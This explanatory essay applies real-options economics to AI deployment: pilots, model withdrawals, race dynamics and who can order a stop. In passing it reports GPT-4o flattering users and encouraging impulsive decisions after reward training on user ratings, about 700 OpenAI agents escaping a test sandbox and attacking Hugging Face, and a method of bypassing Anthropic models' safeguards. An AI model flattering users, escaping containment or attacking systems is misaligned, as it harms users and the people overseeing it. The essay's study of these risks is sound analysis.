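What a firm learns from a pilot also has to remain useful when the model changes. If it finds out which of its records are reliable, or how to recognise a bad answer, it can use that knowledge with any model, but it may learn almost nothing from a polished demonstration built around one model's quirks. Tewari recommends deciding in advance which results would lead to deployment and which would end the pilot, since a pilot with no such rule can go on costing money indefinitely.

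### When faster progress is a reason to hold back

Suppose the firm learns that AI will improve by 0.1 more than it had thought, whichever of the two middle-row outcomes occurs. If a system deployed now absorbs 20 percent of that improvement, deploying now gains 0.019. The pilot gains 0.057, because the firm would use the whole improvement, though only in the half of cases where it deploys. Faster progress then makes AI more valuable but immediate deployment less attractive relative to the pilot. Deploying now gains more than the pilot if the system absorbs over 60 percent of the improvement; at 80 percent, for example, it gains 0.076.

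Modular design can therefore justify early commitment. In Tewari's main example, deploying beats the alternatives only if the system absorbs at least 48 percent of the improvement. The same formula gives a threshold of about 66 percent if the firm expects AI to reach only 1.4, because there is then little improvement to absorb. If the firm expects 2.4, the threshold is about 73 percent, because the pilot is then so valuable. Tewari does not claim that this U-shape holds in general. His analysis also leaves out the drawbacks of modularity. A system that works with several models usually takes longer to build and may run more slowly.

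A modular system should also be easier to stop using, because a company that can upgrade its model can probably also remove a faulty one. This has no value in Tewari's model, where a deployed system always earns something and the firm therefore never has a reason to withdraw it.

The ranking can change once a system can do harm. Suppose the deployment worth 0.358 has a 20 percent chance of a fault that would cost 3 in the second period. If the firm can't withdraw the system, deploying is worth −0.212. If it can withdraw at no cost as soon as the fault appears, it gives up only the second period's earnings of 1.64, and deploying is worth 0.046. The abort option is worth the difference, about 0.26. But a pilot that always revealed the fault before full deployment would now be worth 0.070, so the firm should run the pilot after all. If withdrawal cost 1, deploying would be worth −0.144 and the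 abort option only about 0.07.

### Patches and pivots

Developers also choose how much to change in each release. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) starts from a pattern he sees at the major AI companies: long quiet periods, bursts of small updates, and occasionally a new kind of model. He calls the small updates "patches" and the large changes "pivots". Patches cost less than pivots and are easier to reverse.

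In his model, a developer watches a private measure of its technical standing and reputation, which moves up and down at random. The developer releases nothing while the measure stays between two triggers. If the measure falls to the lower trigger, the developer releases a patch, and if it rises to the upper trigger, the developer makes a pivot. Each kind of release has its own target, to which it resets the measure. The conditions that determine the triggers resemble those for the mine owner deciding when to close.

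The developer also controls how often it publishes evidence about its models, such as test results. Outsiders can't see the private measure, so they judge the developer by what it publishes, and customers adopt its product once their opinion is high enough. Buhai finds that if controlling publication costs little enough, the developer should announce short silences when it is close to a decision, so that no noisy result can suddenly shift public opinion during that time.

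The model makes three predictions:

- Just before a major release, the developer should publish less often and its results should vary less, with a burst at the release itself.
- After a release, published performance should settle at one of two levels, one for patches and one for pivots.
- A developer's debts should not affect when it releases easily reversed patches, but may distort the timing of pivots.

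Buhai proposes checking these predictions against release notes, evaluation reports and safety notices, but reports no results. The debt prediction would be the most informative to check. Silence before a launch would be less informative, because staff could simply be busy preparing for it, and most theories of product launches would allow for that.

If the prediction about silence is right, people outside the company who might want to stop a release would receive the least new evidence shortly before the step that is hardest to reverse.

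### When nobody knows how harmful the technology is

So far the firm has counted only its own gains and losses. A society deciding how quickly to adopt AI also has to count the harm to everyone else, and two economic models of that decision lead to different recommendations.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for gradual adoption. In their model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, a sector that has adopted it has a probability η of being stuck with it, and otherwise switches back. They give the example of schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

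A sector should adopt the new technology when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive. Suppose the old technology produces 100 a year and the new one 120, growing at 1 and 2 percent, and the discount rate is 5 percent. A disaster would do damage worth twice the new technology's output. Being stuck would then cost 6,500 in present value: 2,500 in lost output from the old technology and 4,000 in damage beyond what the new one produces. If λ is 5 percent, the sector should adopt only when μ is below the following level:

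| Probability of being stuck | Adopt if the probability of disaster is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 0 | any level |

The last row shows that, in this model, a society that could always switch back would have no reason to delay.

Faster progress can again be a reason for caution, because a more capable technology does more damage. If the new technology grew at 4 percent a year and the probability of being stuck were 50 percent, the limit would fall from 12 percent to about 5.5 percent.

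Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, but only slowly. With these figures, a probability of 20 percent would fall to about 13 percent after ten years. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger simply as time passes, however many sectors are using the technology. They note that firms that bear only part of the damage will adopt too quickly, and suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low.

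Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption about learning, which he calls "lab learning". He compares it with learning through use, in which society discovers harm only if people adopt the technology. In his two-period model, full adoption brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ, the technology is harmful and also does damage L, which is greater than b. If a share x of the economy adopts a harmful technology in the first period, society discovers the harm with probability x.

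If society can reverse its decision, it should adopt fully whenever

μ < (1 + γ)b / (L + γb)

once a sign error in the printed threshold is corrected. With b at 1, L at 3 and γ at 0.9, the limit is about 49 percent. Without learning, it would be 33 percent. Suppose μ is 40 percent. Society can expect to lose 0.2 in the first period, but it then knows whether to continue, and the 60 percent chance of a harmless second period is worth 0.54 today. Adopting is worth 0.34 overall. If society had to keep the technology for both periods, adopting would be worth −0.38, so the abort option is worth 0.72.

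When adoption is irreversible, each sector that adopts early helps to reveal the harm but may then be stuck with it. From Gans's payoffs, the best share to adopt in the first period is

x = ½ + (b − μL) / (2γμ(L − b))

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and the plan as a whole is worth having. With the same figures, and a lab that detects harm half the time, the best first-period adoption is:

| How society learns about harm | Can it reverse adoption? | If harm has a 30% chance | If harm has a 35% chance |
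|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't learn | Either | 100% | 0 |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 59% | 46% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0 |
| In the lab | No | 0 | 0 |

The technology is worth adopting on average at 30 percent but not at 35 percent. When it is worth adopting on average, in both models society should adopt it fully if the decision can be reversed and less than fully if it can't. The source of learning matters more when the technology looks slightly harmful on average. Society then loses little by waiting for lab results, but if only use can reveal the harm, a society that never adopts the technology will never learn whether it is harmful.

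Most technologies probably fall between these cases. Laboratory tests can show whether a model gives dangerous instructions, but Gans points out that they may miss effects that appear only when people change their behaviour. For example, a social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still alter how millions of people talk to each other.

A good pilot can combine the advantages of both kinds of learning. Suppose the chance of harm is 35 percent, adoption is irreversible, and a pilot covering 5 percent of the economy would reveal the harm 80 percent of the time. A plan that uses this pilot is worth about 0.43. The best plan in Gans's model is worth 0.09, because there a pilot of the same size reveals harm only 5 percent of the time. What a pilot measures may therefore matter much more than how much of the economy it covers.

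Society can also spend money on reducing the damage, for example on cybersecurity or on support for people who lose their jobs. Gans finds that when adoption is reversible and harm is discovered through use, this spending weakens the case for adopting quickly in order to learn, because the knowledge would prevent less damage.

### How OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025

OpenAI's published accounts of its withdrawals show how long a reversal takes. Its update of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, was a patch in Buhai's sense. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions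 that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

The company therefore took about two days to recognise the problem and another two to finish removing the update. By then the update had reached a very large audience. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The abort payoff was fairly high because the old model still existed and users had known the new one for only a few days. But restoring the old model could not undo advice that people had already followed.

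OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Before release, the update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users had liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

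This partly supports Gans, since the company became certain only after full release. But the lab had also produced a warning. The pilot with users failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger pilot with the same measure would probably have made the company more confident in the same mistake. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

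With a better signal, a developer can stop quickly and without much debate. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it did so because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Withdrawing the whole of GPT-4o was much harder. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, points out that users had no notice period. Software developers who used the models through OpenAI's API kept their access.

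Many users objected, and the next day chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. They could turn it back on in settings that weekend, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that it was back in the menu for all paying users by August 12, so the full reversal took five days.

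OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It used their comments when designing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o a second time, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, and it removed the model on February 13. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

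In August 2025 Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, but the notice that ChatGPT users received did not rise steadily:

| Model | Announced | Removed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | April 10, 2025 | April 30, 2025 | 20 days |
| GPT-4o | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, second removal | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
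| o3 | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |

If the 0.1 percent figure is a share of at least the 700 million weekly users that Willison gives for August 2025, about 700,000 people or more were still choosing GPT-4o every day.

A developer can avoid these difficulties by stopping before release. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the launch had been planned for October. OpenAI lost the money it would have earned, but no user had to give up a model they already used. The decision isn't always the developer's. Three months earlier, the US government had made Anthropic disable two models three days after launch, as Stan reported in *US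 orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### How dependence lowers the abort payoff

OpenAI withdrew the flattering update after only a few days, but GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months when it was replaced in August 2025. The change was also smaller in April, when users went back to an earlier version of the same model, than in August, when they had to switch to a noticeably different one. Still, the longer a model is in service, the more routines and tools people build around it, and the more they lose when it is withdrawn.

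Suppose that withdrawing a model does its users 2 units of harm for every month it has been available, and the developer discovers a fault that would do 30 units of further harm if the model stays in use. After three months, the abort payoff is −6, so withdrawing the model is better than continuing by 24. After a year, it is better by only 6. At 15 months the two options are equally harmful, and after that the developer should keep the faulty model running unless it can reduce the harm of withdrawal.

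Acemoglu and Lensman treat the probability of being stuck as fixed, and Gans treats adoption as either reversible or not. With a chatbot, adoption may start out reversible and gradually become less so. This is a reason to look hardest for problems in the first weeks, while stopping is still easy. It is also a reason to run pilots with an announced end date, because people are less likely to build their work around something they know will disappear.

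Users' dependence on a model can itself be a harm. Before it launched GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who pointed out that a chatbot should be careful about giving life advice, but that people who already rely on it for that could experience its sudden removal as a painful loss. When users become too attached to a model, the developer has a stronger reason to withdraw it, but withdrawing it also does more harm. Those users' ratings are then a poor guide to whether the model should stay.

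The abort payoff can also recover. OpenAI restored GPT-4o, gave its newer models more of the qualities that people missed, and waited until most users had switched to them before withdrawing GPT-4o again. In the example above, a replacement that halved users' losses would make it worthwhile to withdraw the faulty model for up to 30 months instead of 15.

Notice also reduces users' losses, but it leaves the model running during the notice period. If a month's notice would reduce users' losses by 10 units, the developer should give notice when the fault does 4 units of harm a month, but withdraw the model at once when it does 15. Notice also gives users time to object. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would retire ChatGPT's older voice mode in 30 days, but in September it kept the mode available after users said how much they valued it.

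When a model has a dangerous fault, there may not be time to give notice or build a replacement. The developer needs an earlier version ready to take over, as OpenAI had in April. Keeping one ready costs money even if the developer never uses it, and that version must be acceptable to users and free of the same fault.

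## Why rivals and institutions fail to use the option

A developer can have a replacement ready and still not withdraw a faulty model. It may fear losing customers to a rival, or its managers may have staked their careers on the project. Sometimes nobody has the power to order a stop.

### A race to deploy

A firm without rivals has more reason to wait when the possible loss is larger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this isn't true in a race where a failure would hurt both rivals equally. Tan's main example is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work people do.

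In his model, a deployed system succeeds with probability π and then yields a prize V. The rival that deploys first, the leader, pays I and keeps most of the prize, while the follower gets a share S. If the system fails, the catastrophe costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better when

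V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

but deployment pays for the leader only when

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Suppose the probability of success is 0.9, the follower's share is 0.1, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 100. A rival deploys once the prize exceeds about 13.9, although deploying has a positive expected payoff only above about 24.7. At a prize of 20, the leader expects to lose 3.8 and the follower 8.2, so each rival would rather lead.

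If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead, the second threshold rises to about 136 and the first stays at 13.9. With a prize of 20, both rivals now expect to lose more than 90, but leading is still better by the same 4.4. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

Waiting would be valuable if both rivals did it. Tan assumes that the chance of failure falls exponentially with time spent on safety research, so doubling the time would cut that chance from 10 percent to 1 percent. With a prize of 20 and a loss of 100 from a catastrophe, the leader would gain 6.8 from waiting together and the follower about 1, ignoring discounting. But a firm that waits alone gets none of this gain, because its rival deploys while the chance of failure is still 10 percent.

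The race gets worse if each rival thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a firm believes that its own system has a 90 percent chance of success and its rival's only 85 percent. Letting the rival go first then adds to the danger, so the firm deploys once the prize exceeds about 6.9. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, it should deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. Both rivals can hold this belief, although at most one can be right.

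The size of a catastrophe cancels out exactly only if it harms the leader and the follower equally. If the leader loses 100 and the follower loses 80, the threshold for racing rises from 13.9 to 16.7. If they lose 1,000 and 800, it rises to 41.7.

### When the rival might wait too

Tan's comparison also assumes that somebody will deploy, because he gives no payoff for the case in which both rivals hold back. Suppose that payoff is zero. Suppose also that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first pays the 10. At a prize of 20 and a catastrophe cost of 100, a firm can expect:

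| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0 | −8.2 |
| Firm deploys | −3.8 | −6.0 |

The firm should deploy if its rival will deploy, and wait if its rival will wait. If it is unsure, it should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 63 percent likely to deploy. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, that threshold rises to about 98 percent. A larger catastrophe therefore does deter a firm that thinks its rival might hold back. Tan's result holds when each rival is certain that the other is about to deploy, but it is too pessimistic when they are less sure.

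Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion. In their model, two countries each choose a careful pace or a faster one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the other gets B, and if either speeds up, both lose c. A careful country facing a fast one has a probability x, below one half, of being first. Two careful countries have no reason to speed up when

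c > (½ − x)(A − B)

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is one quarter, the right-hand side is 20. If c is 10, each country gains by speeding up regardless of what the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 30, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing, because once one country has sped up, the other cannot avoid the shared loss by being careful and would only fall behind.

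Rivals can still show restraint in the dilemma if careful development earns them more in the meantime. If c is 10 and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each period, careful development has to earn about 1.1 more per period than speeding up alone would. This may be hard in a market that rewards whoever releases the best model first.

Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. The distinction is fair, but the disagreement then depends on what each rival expects the other to do. In either model, a firm that can verify that its rival is far from deploying has good reason to wait. Tan warns that the same monitoring could set off a final sprint, because a firm that learns its rival is almost ready may deploy an unsafe system first.

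*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates how likely a catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to be stable. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent probability is enough. The rivals would still have to convince each other that they had paused.

The models also differ on the effect of a limited disaster that frightens everyone. Tan expects it to change little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs. In the table above, such a disaster could help on its own by convincing both rivals that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought.

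### Paying for the damage or sharing the prize

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. He first calculates when deployment would be worthwhile for the two rivals together, counting the harm to both. With the original figures, the prize must exceed about 33.3.

One remedy is to make the leader liable for a failure. If the follower gets none of the prize, a penalty of twice the catastrophe cost, here 200, makes each rival wait until the prize reaches the joint threshold. In the example, where the follower gets a tenth, a penalty of 140 is enough. Tan accepts that no firm or country could pay twice the cost of global ruin, and that nobody might be left to collect it. He therefore suggests that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

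Tan's formula doesn't quite describe this proposal. Under the formula, a developer pays the penalty only if the system fails, which has a 10 percent chance, whereas an uncertified developer would lose its deposit for certain. Losing 14 for certain deters as much as a 10 percent chance of losing 140. The deposit could therefore be much smaller than Tan suggests, provided that somebody is competent to issue the certificates.

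The other remedy is to share the prize. Raising the follower's share from a tenth to a third also moves the threshold for racing to 33.3. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the share has to be about 48 percent. Developers could commit to sharing through a windfall clause, which is a promise to give away part of any enormous future profits.

If the rivals share the prize equally, leading has no advantage, however large the prize. Each would then rather let the other pay the 10, so both might hold back even after the system had become safe. Tan considers too much delay a tolerable risk when the alternative is ruin. A more serious problem is that the winner may be powerful enough to break the promise to share.

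### Projects that never quite fail

Even a firm with no rivals may find it hard to stop. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that many business projects should not be called real options, because the firm has no clear point at which to abandon them. The holder of an option on a share can look up the share's price, cannot influence it, and knows when the option expires. By contrast, a team developing a new product can change the product and its intended customers, and often has no deadline.

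Such a team can always find a reason to continue. Missing a technical target shows only that the team could not reach it with that budget in that time. Nobody can prove that another year or another group of customers would not bring success. The more new directions the team discovers, the harder it is to say that the project has failed.

People inside the firm also have different interests. An executive who oversees many projects can drop one without much consequence, but the manager of that project may damage their career by ending it. At one technology company, Adner and Levinthal heard about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally recognised it should end but repeatedly allowed to continue.

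The pilot in the previous section was worth 0.412 when the quality of next period's AI was most uncertain. It is worth only 0.032 if the firm always finds a reason to go ahead, even after bad news, because paying in stages helps little when the firm will pay for every stage regardless.

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix the project's market, milestones and deadline at the start. The firm can then stop when the team misses a milestone, without having to prove that success is impossible. But the firm may also throw away useful discoveries. For example, a chatbot that fails at answering customers' complaints might turn out to be good at sorting them. *Real options and real tradeoffs*, their reply to critics, insists that this is a strategic trade-off and not just a problem of implementation.

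A firm could soften the trade-off by ending the original project on time and judging the new idea separately against other proposals. This seems especially important for general-purpose AI models, because their developers can almost always suggest another use for them.

### Gold mines and cancer drugs

Studies of real abandonment decisions partly support the theory. Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. Of these, 213 closed at least once, including 86 whose owners blamed the low gold price, and 26 later reopened.

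The owners behaved much as option theory predicts. A typical mine that was open one year had a 91.5 percent chance of being open the next, compared with 16.0 percent for one that was closed. This persistence is the hysteresis Dixit described. Owners were also more likely to keep an open mine running when the gold price was more volatile. Using data up to 1996, the model correctly predicted 78 percent of the openings and closings in 1997.

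However, the decision also depended on the rest of the company. When a company's other mines had operating costs one standard deviation above average, the chance that an open mine stayed open fell from 96.2 to 92.6 percent. Shared facilities don't seem to explain this, because mines in the same state or province had no stronger effect than distant ones. Moel and Tufano suspect the cause is how companies allocate money internally. Profits elsewhere in the company may let managers keep open a mine they would otherwise close.

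Companies with only one mine were more likely to close it. An open mine had an estimated 37 percent chance of staying open if it was its company's only mine, and 65 percent otherwise. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the 91.5 percent for a typical mine, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The version published in 2002 used the same 285 mines and also concluded that option theory and the firm's circumstances both help explain closures.

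In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) found the opposite pattern among drug companies. They studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Young firms that had never successfully developed a drug were more likely than mature firms to move a candidate from Phase I, which mainly tests safety, to Phase II, which looks for signs that the drug works. The young firms' Phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their candidates went on to the large trials of Phase III.

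The pattern was stronger among young firms with large cash reserves. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with only one viable drug are reluctant to give it up, even when dropping it would benefit shareholders. Managers with several drugs in development drop the weak ones more willingly.

Mining companies with several projects were slower to close a mine, while drug developers with several projects found it easier to stop one. Money may explain the difference. A company whose only mine is losing money has nothing to cover the losses, while a young drug firm with plenty of cash can continue for years. In both industries, firms kept going when they could afford to and the people in charge had reasons not to stop. An AI company with one main product and generous investors would be in the same position.

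*Real Option Exercise* (Decaire, Gilje and Taillard, 2020) found that competitors' choices were as useful as volatility and similar factors in explaining when firms exercised real options. The study covers decisions to invest, not to abandon. Following a better-informed competitor can be sensible, but an AI developer that treats a competitor's launch as proof of safety may be copying a company that knew no more than it did.

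### Who can order a stop

Giving the abort decision to someone outside the project avoids some of these conflicts of interest. That person still needs the authority to stop the project, a clear trigger for doing so and a fallback plan.

A stop can go unused even when it works. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, people walked past without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to press. He died ten days later. Giving everyone the right to stop a machine does not make stopping it any particular person's duty, which is a good reason to assign that duty to someone.

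It may be unclear who is able to stop AI agents. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. Two language models classified the incidents under rules fixed in advance. The 80 percent may be too high for AI failures in general, because failures stopped early are less likely to be recorded as incidents.

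The law does little to fill these gaps. Perez found binding requirements on stopping in only seven of 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, one of the more specific provisions, requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". For the database migration, cutting the power during the switch should not be enough. Perez objects that such rules rarely specify who may stop the system or what counts as a safe state. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Act's duties for high-risk systems now apply from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

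The US order that made Anthropic disable two models in June 2026 shows how blunt a stop can be without such rules. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government never published the order or stated its legal basis. It had objected to a method of bypassing the models' safeguards. Access returned in stages until July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block that method. If a law had set out the evidence required for a stop and the conditions for resuming, both sides could have argued about whether those requirements were met, not only about the government's judgement.

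A clear legal power to stop an AI system is of little use if stopping would do too much harm. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, imagines two hospitals that use AI systems. In the first, a committee can order a suspension, but the hospital has no safe way to treat patients without the system. In the second, switching to another system would be easy, but nobody has a duty to consider evidence that the current one is faulty. The first hospital needs a working alternative, while the second needs someone responsible for reviewing the evidence and deciding whether to switch.

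Tran regards a tested move to another system, a funded backup plan and experienced staff as better evidence of a real alternative than a list of suppliers or a right to cancel the contract. These standards are sensible, but his conceptual review does not test whether hospitals that meet them stop faulty systems sooner.

A company should also set the trigger before trouble starts, so that the project's managers can't redefine failure after seeing the results. Adner and Levinthal want fixed milestones for the same reason. The company might decide, for example, that a certain rise in automatically flagged conversations will suspend a model until a named person has reviewed it.

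These conditions must all hold at once. Suppose that in the database migration an operator must see the warning in time, have the authority to act, have a working fallback and succeed in stopping the agent. If each condition has an independent 90 percent chance of holding, all four hold only 66 percent of the time, which reduces the option value from 27.45 to about 18. Raising one of those chances to 100 percent increases the value only to about 20.

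Developers have also discussed slowing down together. According to Perez, over 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 saying that countries should be able to jointly control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside companies and coordinating checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day.

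Coordination of this kind addresses the central problem in the race models, which is that each firm has reason to hold back only if it expects the others to. But an endorsement does not commit anyone to pause. A usable commitment would also specify what result triggers a pause, who decides, how to check on rivals, and when work can restart. A promise to pause only if others do is safer for a firm to make, but it lapses as soon as one rival refuses. Perez adds that the proposals concern how fast companies develop AI and do not settle how to stop a system already in use.

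### Trusting a stop too much

A company that can reliably stop a project should be more willing to start one. In the migration example, a company with no way to stop should start only if the chance of success is at least 64 percent. With the half-way check and a stop that always works, 36 percent is enough. The lower threshold is reasonable because the company can avoid many of the losses.

An unreliable stop can be worse than none if the company overestimates how well it works. Suppose the chance of success is 40 percent and the company thinks the stop always works. It values the migration at 5.4 and starts. If the stop really works only half the time, the migration is worth −27.3. Without any stop, the company would have refused the migration and lost nothing.

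Adner and Levinthal warned of a similar mistake in business. A firm that assumes it will abandon failing projects may approve investments that would fail a net present value test, and then lose money because it never abandons them. Competition probably adds to the temptation, since managers who already want to launch can cite the stop button as a respectable reason to do so.

The evidence that this happens with AI is indirect. Perez's incidents show that stops are often missing, but not whether the developers had counted on having one. OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them with reduced safeguards in a sandbox that it expected to contain them. Trust in the sandbox may have made the reduced safeguards seem acceptable, but the company was testing how well its models could hack, which may require fewer safeguards anyway. Researchers could get stronger evidence by telling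 similar teams different things about how reliably they could reverse the same launch, then asking each team whether to go ahead.

A company can protect itself by rehearsing the stop and using the measured success rate in its launch decision. The migration with a 40 percent chance of success is worth starting only if the stop works at least 92 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the stop is that reliable, the company would need about 35 successful rehearsals in a row, under conditions close to those of a real failure.
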